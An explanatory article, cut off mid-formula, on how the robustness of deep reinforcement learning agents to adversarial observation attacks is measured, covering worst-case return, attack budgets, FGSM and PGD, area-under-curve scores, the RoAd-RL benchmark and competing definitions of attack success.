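# How the robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents is measured

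## The agent, the attack and what a robustness score is made of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a task by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and after every action it receives a number called the reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have trained these agents to play Go, handle objects with robot arms and drive.

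Neural networks have a well-known weakness in that a change to the input that no person would notice can flip the output. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (2018), Behzadan and Munir's survey of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, traces the work on agents to early 2017, when the two of them, and also Huang, Papernot and colleagues in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), showed that trained agents have this weakness too. Many attacks and defences have followed, and papers on them nearly always report the outcome as a number. Loosely, this number should measure how much of its performance an agent keeps when someone interferes with it. What it actually measures depends on how the agent works and what the attacker may do.

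### How an agent acts

An agent acts in a sequence of steps. At step *t*, the environment is in a state *s*ₜ. In the game Pong, the state consists of the positions and movements of the ball and the two paddles. The agent receives an observation of the state, which may be complete or limited to what a camera picks up. Its policy, the trained rule that maps observations to actions, then yields an action *a*ₜ. The environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward *r*ₜ. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while with a stochastic policy the network outputs a probability for each action and the agent draws one.

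An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in it:

$$G = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}$$

where *T* is the number of steps. During training, researchers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor that shrinks with time, so that early rewards count for more than late ones. For a published score they may leave the discount out, as Huang and colleagues did when they averaged the return over ten episodes.

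Four training algorithms appear often in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the return the agent can expect after each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains a policy together with an estimate of how good each state is, while several copies of the agent gather experience in parallel. PPO (proximal policy optimization) improves the policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. SAC (soft actor-critic), like A3C, trains a policy alongside value estimates, but it reuses old experience and gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions.

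The test tasks are mostly small and need little compute. In Atari games the network receives the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chooses joystick moves. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the agent has to move jointed figures such as Hopper and Walker2d forward, and its actions are continuous quantities rather than choices from a short list. In LunarLander the agent observes eight numbers and has to land a small spacecraft. On grid maps it has to find a path around obstacles from a start to a goal.

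In all of these tasks, unlike in image classification, the agent's next observation depends on its last action, so the agent partly produces its own test data. A classifier is tested on fixed images, each with a correct label, and its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. If an attacker makes it take a cat for a dog, that is one error, and the next image is unaffected. In an example from Pong, Huang and colleagues altered the input at a single moment, and the agent chose a different move, missed the ball and lost the point. The rest of the game then differed from the one it would have played.

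The damage can therefore grow as perturbations compound along the run (*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The robustness benchmark *ARB4WM* (2026) traces the effect from actions to future states and then to the accumulated return. The reward may also arrive long after the mistake. In Behzadan and Munir's example of chess, a player may get no reward until the game is over, so nobody can mark each move right or wrong as it is made.

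But a changed action can also be harmless, so counting changed actions does not measure how much reward the agent loses. If a paddle briefly moves the wrong way while the ball is at the far side of the screen, the agent has time to recover. Behzadan and Munir report supporting evidence from Lin and colleagues, whose attack did as much damage by disturbing only a quarter of the observations, at well-chosen moments, as by disturbing all of them.

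### Changing what the agent observes

Most papers test an attack on observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave it the form that later work largely follows. The attacker is a function ν that turns the true state into a false observation:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \|\nu(s_t) - s_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

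Here π is the policy and *p* gives the probabilities of the next state. The agent draws its action based on the false observation ν(*s*ₜ), but the environment moves on from the true state *s*ₜ, which the attacker has not changed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car whose satellite positioning is slightly off. The car plans a sensible route from where it seems to be, but hits a wall because its true position is different.

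The last term sets the perturbation budget ε. The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest single difference, so no pixel or sensor value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the inputs, so budgets for different tasks cannot be compared by size alone. For Atari, Zhang and colleagues scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and set ε to 1/255, which is one grey level in an 8-bit image. For MuJoCo, they normalise the state and set ε to 0.075 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d.

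Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total amount of change instead of the largest single difference, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily and leave the rest unchanged. In Pong, the best use of that budget was to paint a fake ball below the real one. For the same nominal ε, this version lowered returns the most, but a person could see the change. With the usual limit on the largest difference, a budget of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more, although the altered images were identical to the originals once converted to 8-bit form.

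Two recipes for finding a harmful change account for a large share of published tests. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers, works out in which direction each input value would raise a loss and moves every value by the full ε in that direction:

$$\tilde{s} = s + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(\pi, s)\big)$$

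An agent has no correct label for computing the loss *L*, so Huang and colleagues used the policy's preferred action as the label. Raising the loss then pushes the agent away from that action.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2017), takes several smaller steps of the same kind. It recomputes the gradient after each step and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the ε range. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library and benchmark for tests of this sort, uses ten steps of ε/10 by default.

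Zhang and colleagues used ten-step PGD to attack an undefended DQN agent playing Pong, changing no pixel by more than one grey level. The agent's return fell from 21, the best possible result, to −21, the worst.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. An attacker might amplify or reverse an action after the agent has chosen it. During training, an attacker can tamper with the stored experience the agent learns from or falsify the reward, for instance by spoofing the satellite signal a vehicle uses to compute its distance to the destination. In a two-player game, the opponent's behaviour can itself be the attack.

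A score for one of these threats does not carry over to another. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) explains that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision at that step, whereas a change to the environment's dynamics alters the next state whatever the agent decides. The terminology can be confusing because some authors use "robust reinforcement learning" for agents that cope with altered dynamics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, warns against confusing that sense with robustness to false observations.

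### Robustness as a worst case

With the attack fixed in this way, robustness has an exact definition. The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest expected return that any attacker within the budget could force:

$$G_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\nu \,:\, \nu(s) \in B(s)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\,[\,G\,]$$

*B*(*s*) is the set of observations within ε of the true state, and 𝔼 is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. The minimum is taken over all allowed attackers, including those nobody has thought of. The minimum value therefore depends on the policy, the task and the budget, not on any particular attack.

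Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed policy this quantity obeys a recursive equation, here in their discounted version, with γ as the discount factor:

$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

*V*(*s*) is the return the agent can still expect from state *s* under the strongest attacker, which in every state picks the false observation that minimises the immediate reward *R* plus the return that follows. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for *V* converges to the correct values. This calculation is short for a task with a few states but infeasible for Atari, which has too many possible screens for a computer to list.

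In their usual form, FGSM and PGD search only for the observation that most disrupts the agent's current decision, without accounting for the new action's later consequences. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) recounts Madry and colleagues' argument that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients, but that argument concerns a classifier's loss on a single input, so it guarantees nothing about an agent's return over an episode.

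Apart from sampling error, the return measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case return, and a stronger attack may produce a lower one. Certified bounds, the subject of *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), instead give a proven lower bound. Pong is an exception because the PGD test drove the undefended agent's score to −21, the lowest the game allows, so no stronger attack could reduce it further.

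A high clean return, meaning the return without an attack, does not show that an agent is robust. Zhang and colleagues built a toy task with three states in which the best policy under normal conditions earns nothing once an attacker swaps the observations. A random policy ignores its observations, so the attack does not affect it and it still earns some reward. Schott and colleagues note that if the set of allowed perturbations is extremely large, the training objective favours an agent that gives every action the same probability in every state. A worst-case return is therefore informative only if a real disturbance could plausibly be as large as the attack budget allows.

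### Five choices behind every score

A published robustness score is therefore the result for one policy on one task under one attack, using one measure and one averaging method. Changing any of these five choices can change the score.

Two policies trained by the same algorithm on the same game can differ because training started from different random weights. Huang and colleagues therefore trained five policies for each combination of game and algorithm and kept up to three of the best. Zhang and colleagues repeated their PPO training at least 15 times in each environment because the results varied so much from run to run.

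The task matters just as much. Mohan and colleagues tested DQN agents with attack budgets from 0 to 0.05. Over that range, FGSM left the agent with about 79% of its clean score on LunarLander and about 97% on a simulated motorway. The motorway result alone would suggest that the attack has little effect on DQN.

A robustness score depends on the attack used to measure it. Zhang and colleagues' undefended PPO agent on Hopper had a clean return of 3168. With the same ε, random noise reduced the return to 2915, while an attack that pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its usual one reduced it to 1505. The score also depends on what the attacker knows. Huang and colleagues' attacks did less harm when the attacker had no access to the agent's network and computed the perturbations on a substitute.

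An agent can get a perfect score on one measure of robustness and zero on another. One of the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained to resist attacks still scored 21 at Pong, the maximum, under ten-step PGD, but their proof method could not guarantee any of its actions. Both figures are correct, because the zero means only that the method proved nothing, and the agent may still be quite hard to fool.

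Averaging is the choice readers are most likely to overlook. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran five agents against 432 settings of one attack. An agent that collapsed under some settings ranked first by both mean and median, ahead of one that never collapsed.

Papers seldom make the same five choices, so two published percentages may measure very different things. Mohan and colleagues argue that claims of robustness are hard to reproduce or compare because studies differ in attack settings, budgets, measures and reporting.

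### Two invented agents

A small example with made-up data lets us apply different measures to the same events. Two agents, A and B, have to reach a goal on a grid map. The reward is +100 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step, and −50 for falling into a pit, which ends the episode. Without an attack, both agents need 20 steps, so each has a clean return of 100 − 20 = 80. An attacker then alters each agent's observations during five episodes.

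| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean episode | goal in 20 steps, return 80 | goal in 20 steps, return 80 |
| Four episodes under attack | goal in 25 steps, return 75 each | goal in 51 steps, return 49 each |
| Remaining episode under attack | pit at step 5, return −55 | goal in 51 steps, return 49 |
| Steps under attack, all five episodes | 105 | 255 |
| Steps at which the attack changed the action | 5 | 102 |

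The −55 is the sum of −1 for each of the five steps and −50 for the pit. An action counts as changed if the same policy would have chosen a different one given the true observation at that step.

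## Episode return under attack

Papers usually report an agent's return under attack as a mean. For *N* episodes, where *G*ᵢ is the return of episode *i*, it is:

$$\bar{G} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i$$

In the invented example, agent A's return under attack was 75 in four episodes and −55 in the one where it fell into the pit, so its mean is (4 × 75 − 55) / 5 = 49. Agent B's mean is also 49, although B was only slow.

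### Ways to express the loss

To judge a mean of 49, a reader needs the clean return as well, which is 80 for both agents. Several formulas combine the two figures:

$$\text{drop} = \bar G_{\text{clean}} - \bar G_{\text{attacked}} \qquad \text{share retained} = \frac{\bar G_{\text{attacked}}}{\bar G_{\text{clean}}} \qquad \text{scaled drop} = \frac{\bar G_{\text{clean}} - \bar G_{\text{attacked}}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}}$$

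*G*max and *G*min are the highest and lowest returns that the task allows. Both agents lose 31 points and retain 61% of their clean return. The scaled drop also requires a lowest return, which the example does not yet have because an agent that wanders forever keeps losing a point per step. If episodes end after 100 steps, the lowest possible return is −150, for an episode that ends in the pit on the last step. With 80 as the highest possible return, the range is 230 points and both agents lose 13% of it. With a limit of 200 steps, the same behaviour would count as a 9% loss.

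The formulas also react differently to changes in a task's rewards. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the drop grows tenfold and the other two measures stay the same. If the designer instead adds a 100-point bonus to every episode, the share retained rises from 61% to 83% (149 out of 180), although neither agent behaves differently. A percentage of the clean return is meaningful only if a return of zero means something in the task.

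The choice of formula can reverse the ranking of tasks by how much an attack lowers the return. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked simulated robot cars on three navigation tasks and averaged the return over 1,000 episodes. Their own attack shifts the agent's whole distribution of action probabilities instead of targeting one sampled action. With 100 iterations, it lowered the return from 42.1 to 33.5 on Circle, from 26.0 to 20.0 on Goal and from 9.1 to 5.4 on Button. The loss in points was largest on Circle (8.7) and smallest on Button (3.8), but as a share of the clean return it was largest on Button (41%) and smallest on Circle (21%).

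Some papers call the drop "adversarial regret". Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, define it at a time *T*:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{adv}}(T) = R_{\text{nominal}}(T) - R_{\text{perturbed}}(T)$$

The two terms are the returns that the undisturbed and the disturbed agent have collected by step *T*, which may be the end of the episode or an earlier point. The choice of *T* can affect how agents compare. At the end of the episode, A and B both have a mean regret of 31. At step 20, when an undisturbed agent reaches the goal, B is still on its way in all five runs and has a regret of 100. Agent A is still on its way in four runs and in the pit in the fifth, which brings its mean regret to 107. Behzadan and Hsu define robustness as the largest regret that an attacker can cause with a fixed number of disturbances, which makes it a worst-case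 measure. In practice they train an attacker to look for this worst case, but it may not find it.

### Return against attack strength

Each return under attack is measured at a single budget ε, and a slightly larger budget may give a very different result. Researchers therefore usually repeat the test at several budgets and plot the mean return against ε. This practice seems to go back to Huang and colleagues in 2017, though Kos and Song may share the credit. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) writes that Kos and Song brought adversarial examples to deep reinforcement learning at the same time as Huang and colleagues.

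Huang and colleagues plotted their curves for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms: DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimization). TRPO, like PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy. They used FGSM as the attack and averaged each point on a curve over ten episodes. Besides the limits on single pixels and on the total change, they tested a limit on the Euclidean length of the change.

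All three attacks can be plotted on one axis because each is allowed as much change, by its own measure, as altering every pixel value by ε would use. The network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values. At ε = 0.001, an attacker limited only in the total can therefore make about 28 units of change, enough to turn 28 values from black to white, which is why a person can see this attack but not the usual one at the same ε.

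The curves fell for every game and every algorithm. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders under the limit on single pixels. Attackers without access to the policy computed perturbations on a substitute, and these lowered the return less when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm than when it was trained with the same one. For most games, however, even perturbations computed on a substitute trained with a different algorithm did considerable damage at larger budgets. With the limit on total change, these perturbations were nearly as harmful as attacks with full access.

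Huang and colleagues kept only policies that had scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations, so their curves start high and a 50% fall is a fall from competent play. This left a small sample, with only one qualifying policy for Seaquest with A3C.

A curve has to become a single number before it can go into a table with many rows. The common choice is the area under it:

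$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \bar G(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{normalised AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here *Ḡ*(ε) is the mean return at budget ε. Without an attack, the curve is a flat line at the clean return, so the clean area is that return times the largest budget. A normalised area of 1 means that, averaged over the budgets, the attack did not change the mean return.

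### Dividing by the clean return

The normalised area is a share of the clean return, averaged over budgets, and it inherits the problems of that share. Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed the share for a single budget under the name "relative robustness":

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{\bar G_{\text{attacked}}}{\bar G_{\text{clean}}} \cdot 100\%$$

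Qu and colleagues offered the ratio as a complement to the raw return, and reported both, because papers were comparing returns under attack between agents that had not performed equally well without an attack. A high return could therefore come from skill at the game rather than resistance to the attack.

Reporting both relative robustness and return under attack proved useful because the two measures rank the agents differently on the game Road Runner. The agent that Qu and colleagues trained scored 29,252 without an attack and 32,076 under ten-step PGD, a relative robustness of 109.7%. The rival agent, trained with the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, scored 44,638 and 44,732, or 100.2%. The first agent has the higher relative robustness, but it scored over 12,000 points less under attack. Its apparent gain of 2,824 points is smaller than the spread that Qu and colleagues give for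 either of its scores (6,611 and 7,911), so it is not good evidence that the attack improved the agent's play.

The ratio does not work on Pong, where returns range from −21 to 21. The undefended DQN agent that fell from 21 to −21 gets −100%. A DQN agent trained on attacked observations fell from 10.1 to −21 and gets −207.9%. Both agents lost every point under attack, but the second looks twice as bad because it was the weaker player before the attack. Dividing the drop by the range has the opposite bias. The first agent loses 100% of the range and the second only 74%, because the second started with a lower return.

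Measuring both returns from the floor of the game removes this particular distortion:

$$\frac{\bar G_{\text{attacked}} - G_{\min}}{\bar G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\min}}$$

Both Pong agents then score 0, as they should. But this version requires a known floor, and it is still unstable when the clean return is near that floor.

The comparison has another weakness that no formula can correct. Qu and colleagues took several of their figures from earlier papers, and for one rival agent, the published attack used four PGD steps instead of ten. The table lists that agent's ratios alongside the others, even though it faced a weaker attack.

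### The RoAd-RL benchmark

RoAd-RL, a benchmark by Mohan and colleagues, applies the normalised area on a larger scale. They trained six agents, using DQN, PPO and SAC on both LunarLander and the simulated motorway Highway. They tested each agent without an attack and under FGSM, PGD and JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack), which changes only the few input values that influence the output most. In each of these four settings, they tested the agent with no defence and with each of seven defences that alter the observation just before the agent receives it.

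Mohan and colleagues tested all 192 combinations of six agents, four attack settings and eight defence settings. They ran each combination at budgets of ε = 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed at each budget. This makes 600 episodes per combination and 115,200 in total. Their results table covers the three attacks and seven of the eight defence settings. The figures below are the normalised areas without a defence and, for two defences, the range over the three attacks. Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations, and outlier clipping cuts back values that lie far from recent ones.

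| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA | With temporal smoothing | With outlier clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 | 0.805 to 0.885 | −0.499 to −0.453 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 | 0.825 to 1.316 | −16.7 to −16.4 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 | 0.752 to 0.970 | −0.862 to −0.846 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 | 0.964 to 0.993 | 0.983 to 0.988 |
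| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 | 0.530 to 0.547 | 0.302 to 0.318 |

DQN's 0.793 on LunarLander is an area computed across five attack budgets, and the agent need not have kept 79% of its return at any one of them. Mohan and colleagues do not specify how they compute the area from the five points. With the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, the result is a weighted average of the share of return kept at each budget. The weights are 5% for ε = 0, 10% for 0.005, 20% for 0.01, 40% for 0.025 and 25% for 0.05. An agent that keeps its full return up to 0.025 and drops to zero at 0.05 would then score 0.75. An agent that drops to 74% at 0.005 and stays there would also score about 0.75, although the first agent is clearly the better choice for someone who expects only tiny disturbances.

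The lowest undefended result is SAC's 0.590 on LunarLander under PGD. Mohan and colleagues attribute it to the smooth, continuous policy that SAC learns, which gives a gradient-based attack a clear direction to follow. The comparison with DQN's 0.848 is indirect because RoAd-RL limits the attacks on the two agents differently. It limits the change to each input value for agents with a short list of actions, but the Euclidean length of the whole change for agents with continuous actions. At the same ε, the second limit is stricter, so the attack on SAC did more harm than the attack on DQN even though it could change the input less.

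PPO's results on LunarLander are all above 1, which would suggest that attacks improved the agent. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because their PPO agent had learned the task poorly. Its best average over 200 training episodes was 122.5, against 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC, and a note to the results places it near a random baseline. They suggest that small perturbations acted as random noise that occasionally improved a bad policy, before performance collapsed at larger budgets.

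A weak baseline also explains the −16. An agent with a clean return of 10 that averages −166 with a defence switched on would have a ratio of −16.6. An agent with a clean return of 270 and the same −166 average would get −0.61, which lies between the values DQN and SAC received with outlier clipping. The agent with the −16 may therefore have ended with about as bad a return as those two. Mohan and colleagues do not give the clean returns they divided by, so a reader cannot convert the ratios back into points to check this.

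The figures with outlier clipping hardly vary between attacks, which suggests that the defence itself causes most of the damage. Mohan and colleagues draw the same conclusion for several defences, including a detector that replaces suspicious observations and leaves SAC with about 16% of its return on Highway. They describe temporal smoothing as consistently strong. Smoothing raised SAC's score on LunarLander under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but it reduced SAC's return by almost half on Highway, where the attacks had not hurt the agent.

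### A perfect score on the motorway

PPO on Highway scored 1.000 in all 21 combinations of the three attacks and seven defence settings in the table. Mohan and colleagues treat Highway as a task on which agents are largely robust to attacks and do not discuss this row separately. The explanation below is an inference from their figures.

Smoothing, rounding, clipping and replacing observations reduced SAC's return by up to 85% and DQN's by up to 9% on the same motorway. One agent's return did not change even in the third decimal place. Its policy may have been taking the same action whatever it observed, since an agent that relied on its observations would probably have acted differently at least occasionally.

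The reward rules make this plausible. According to the *Highway* page of the Farama Foundation's simulator documentation, an episode lasts 40 seconds by default, and the reward for speed grows linearly between 20 and 30 metres per second. EnvPool, a library that offers the same task, defaults to one decision per second. The foundation's *Getting Started* page shows that top speed adds 0.4 to the reward and a collision subtracts 1, and its source code gives up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. The simulator normalises the total to between 0 and 1.

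If this last step is a linear rescaling, a car that drives at 20 metres per second and never crashes earns a reward of between 0.67 and 0.73 per decision, depending on its lane. Over 40 decisions, it earns 27 to 29, with an average of 28.0 across the four lanes. The PPO agent's best training average was 28.1, so a car that simply drove slowly would have earned about as much.

The match is only suggestive, since Mohan and colleagues may have changed the default settings. They must have done so for SAC, because its training average of 163.5 is far above the 40 points that the defaults allow. Alternatively, the PPO agent may use its observations of the road but prefer one action so strongly that none of the disturbances could change its choice, or the test code may contain a fault. A simple control would be to run the agent on shuffled or random observations. If it still earns its usual return,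 it is not using its observations.

The return alone cannot distinguish a robust policy from one that ignores its observations. The random policy in the three-state task described earlier was immune to attack because it ignored its observations. Such a policy may even be good enough for driving on an easy motorway, but few people would call it robust.

### What the return leaves out

Despite these problems, return measures the loss in performance on the task's own scale, such as points in Pong, and harmless changes in the agent's actions do not affect it. But it reflects only what the designer chose to reward.

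Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a simulated four-legged robot and recorded its average reward per step, forward speed and fall rate (falls divided by control steps). Under one multi-step variant of FGSM, the average reward dropped by 28%, from 0.941 to 0.674, and the speed by 10%. The fall rate rose from 0.464% to 1.225%, or from about one fall in 216 steps to one in 82.

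The first two figures look much milder than the third because of how the robot's reward is calculated. The reward is 0.3 times the forward speed, up to a cap, minus a penalty for motor effort, with no term for falling. The robot lost 0.27 per step, roughly 0.11 from slower movement and the rest from extra effort. A fall ends the episode, so the robot also loses the reward it would have earned afterwards, but an average per step leaves that loss out. The sum over the whole episode would include it, but a reader still could not tell whether the robot fell or just moved slowly, just as the mean of 49 does not reveal agent A's pit.

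The return also doesn't show how many observations the attacker had to disturb. This matters most when the return has reached its minimum. Behzadan and Hsu tested agents on CartPole, where a cart earns one point for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 500. They trained an attacker that could disturb any step, and they assumed it always succeeded in forcing the action that looked worst for the agent. A DQN agent lost 491 points, a PPO agent 490, and an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, 488. Each agent had only about 10 points left, so the return could hardly distinguish between them.

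When Behzadan and Hsu allowed the attacker at most five disturbances per episode, the regret was 462.5 for DQN, 268.2 for PPO and 224 for A2C. The unlimited test had been too severe to show that A2C withstands a few disturbances much better than DQN.

An attack that is too weak causes the reverse problem, because different agents can all reach the maximum score. At ε = 1/255, the agent that Qu and colleagues trained scored the maximum of 21 in Pong, and so did two agents trained with the method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, so all three looked equally robust. Qu and colleagues then tripled the attack budget for their own agent, and its score dropped to 18.2 under ten-step PGD and 17.1 under fifty-step PGD. They did not test the other two agents at that budget, so the results don't show which of the three is most robust.

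## Attack success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that meet some criterion of success, alongside or instead of the return. The criterion is simple for an image classifier, where any wrong label counts as success, but less obvious for an agent. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the field has no clear definition of a successful attack. Papers use at least five different quantities.

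### Five meanings of success

An attack may count as successful if it changes the agent's action. The action-change rate is the share of steps at which this happens:

$$\text{action-change rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi(\tilde s_t)\neq\pi(s_t)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the policy chooses a different action for the false observation *s̃*ₜ than for the true state *s*ₜ, and 0 otherwise. The rate measures how easily an attacker can change the agent's decisions. With continuous actions, nearly every disturbance changes the action a little, so only changes larger than a set tolerance should count. *BadWAM* (2026), which covers robot models that both predict the future and choose actions, instead reports the average distance between the clean and the attacked action.

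An attacker may also want the agent to take one particular action *a*\*:

$$\text{chosen-action rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\big[a_t = a^*_t\big]$$

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against robot policies, calls this measure "attack precision". The measure helps distinguish an attacker who controls the robot from one who only disrupts it.

If the attacker wants to bring about a particular situation, such as a car hitting a certain obstacle, the criterion is the state in which the agent ends up:

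$$\text{target-state rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[D(s^{(i)}_{\text{end}},\, s^{(i)}_{\text{target}})\le\delta\big]$$

Here *D* is a distance, δ is a tolerance and *N* is the number of attempts. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the goal of steering an agent to a target state from that of minimising its return. Most attacks on trained agents in the survey aim to minimise the return.

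The failure rate shows how often the agent doesn't get its job done:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{episode } i \text{ fails}\big]$$

In a two-player game without draws, the attack success rate is the attacking opponent's win rate. Some path-finding papers instead report the share of generated maps that disrupt the agent's path, which is known as generation precision.

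Tasks such as running have no clear point of success, so the criterion can be a return below some threshold:

$$\text{low-return rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[G_i < (1-\kappa)\,\bar G_{\text{clean}}\big]$$

With κ = 0.2, an attack succeeds if the agent earns over a fifth less than its clean return. The formula works only if the clean return is positive. For an agent with a clean return of −100, the threshold would be −80, so an ordinary episode with no attack would count as a successful attack. In their paper on the four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues set no such threshold. They define a successful attack as one that reduces the expected return, although their inequality also includes attacks that leave it unchanged.

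The two invented agents show how much the criterion matters:

| What counts as a success | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The action changed at a step | 5 of 105 steps, 4.8% | 102 of 255 steps, 40% |
| The agent missed the goal | 1 of 5 episodes, 20% | 0 of 5 episodes, 0% |
| The return was more than a fifth below clean | 1 of 5 episodes, 20% | 5 of 5 episodes, 100% |

B looks much more vulnerable by its actions and returns, but only A ever missed the goal. The success rate also depends on how large a loss of return counts as a success. Under attack, A's four good episodes were about 6% below its clean return, and all of B's were about 39% below. With a threshold of 5%, the attack succeeds every time against both agents. With a threshold of 50%, the rate is 20% for A and 0% for B, so A appears to be the weaker agent.

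### Choosing which steps to attack

An attacker who disturbs every observation may waste most of the effort. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore looked at the share of steps attacked as well as the return. An episode of *L* steps offers 2ᴸ ways to choose which steps to attack, far too many to try, so they used a simple rule. They attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another:

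$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a\mid s) - \min_a \pi(a\mid s) \;\ge\; \beta$$

In Pong, *c* is small while the ball is far away and large just before the agent has to hit it. Lowering the threshold β makes the attacker strike more often.

DQN estimates returns, not probabilities, so Lin and colleagues converted its estimates with the softmax function, which makes the probability of each action proportional to *e* raised to the power of its estimate. As a result, *c* depends on the scale of the rewards. If an agent expects returns of 2 and 1 from its two actions, *c* is 0.46. If every reward were ten times as large, *c* would be above 0.999, although the agent would still choose the same action. A value of β from one game therefore means little in another, but the share of steps attacked can be compared across games.

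At each selected step, Lin and colleagues searched for a small change to the input image that would make the agent take the action it normally ranked lowest. They used Carlini and Wagner's method, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. They stopped the search once no pixel differed by more than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two grey levels.

They tested A3C and DQN agents on five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. They tried several values of the threshold β to find the smallest share of steps they could attack and still reduce the return as much as attacking every step did. This share averaged 25%. Because they found it by testing different values of β on the agents, an attacker who has to fix β in advance may do worse. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, but not in Pong.

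If each of these attacks changed the action, the action-change rate would be 25% in one case and 100% in the other, with the same return. A low rate can therefore mean either that the agent is hard to fool or that the attacker chose the right moments to attack. *PGN* (2023) counts a high share of unchanged actions in the attacker's favour, on the grounds that a bystander can judge only by the agent's actions and will notice little if most of them look normal.

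### A combined score for damage and stealth

Li and colleagues tried to reward both qualities in an attack, damage and stealth, with one number. They trained an attacker, itself a DQN agent, to decide at each step whether to disturb the observation. Let *N*ₜ be the number of steps played so far, *N*ₛ the number attacked and *N*ₐ the number of attacks that changed the action:

$$r_s = \frac{N_a}{N_s} \qquad r_a = \frac{N_s}{N_t} \qquad r_{\text{short}} = r_s - r_a \qquad r_{\text{long}} = \frac{G_{\max}-G}{G_{\max}-G_{\min}}$$

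$$r_{\text{total}} = \alpha\, r_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{long}}$$

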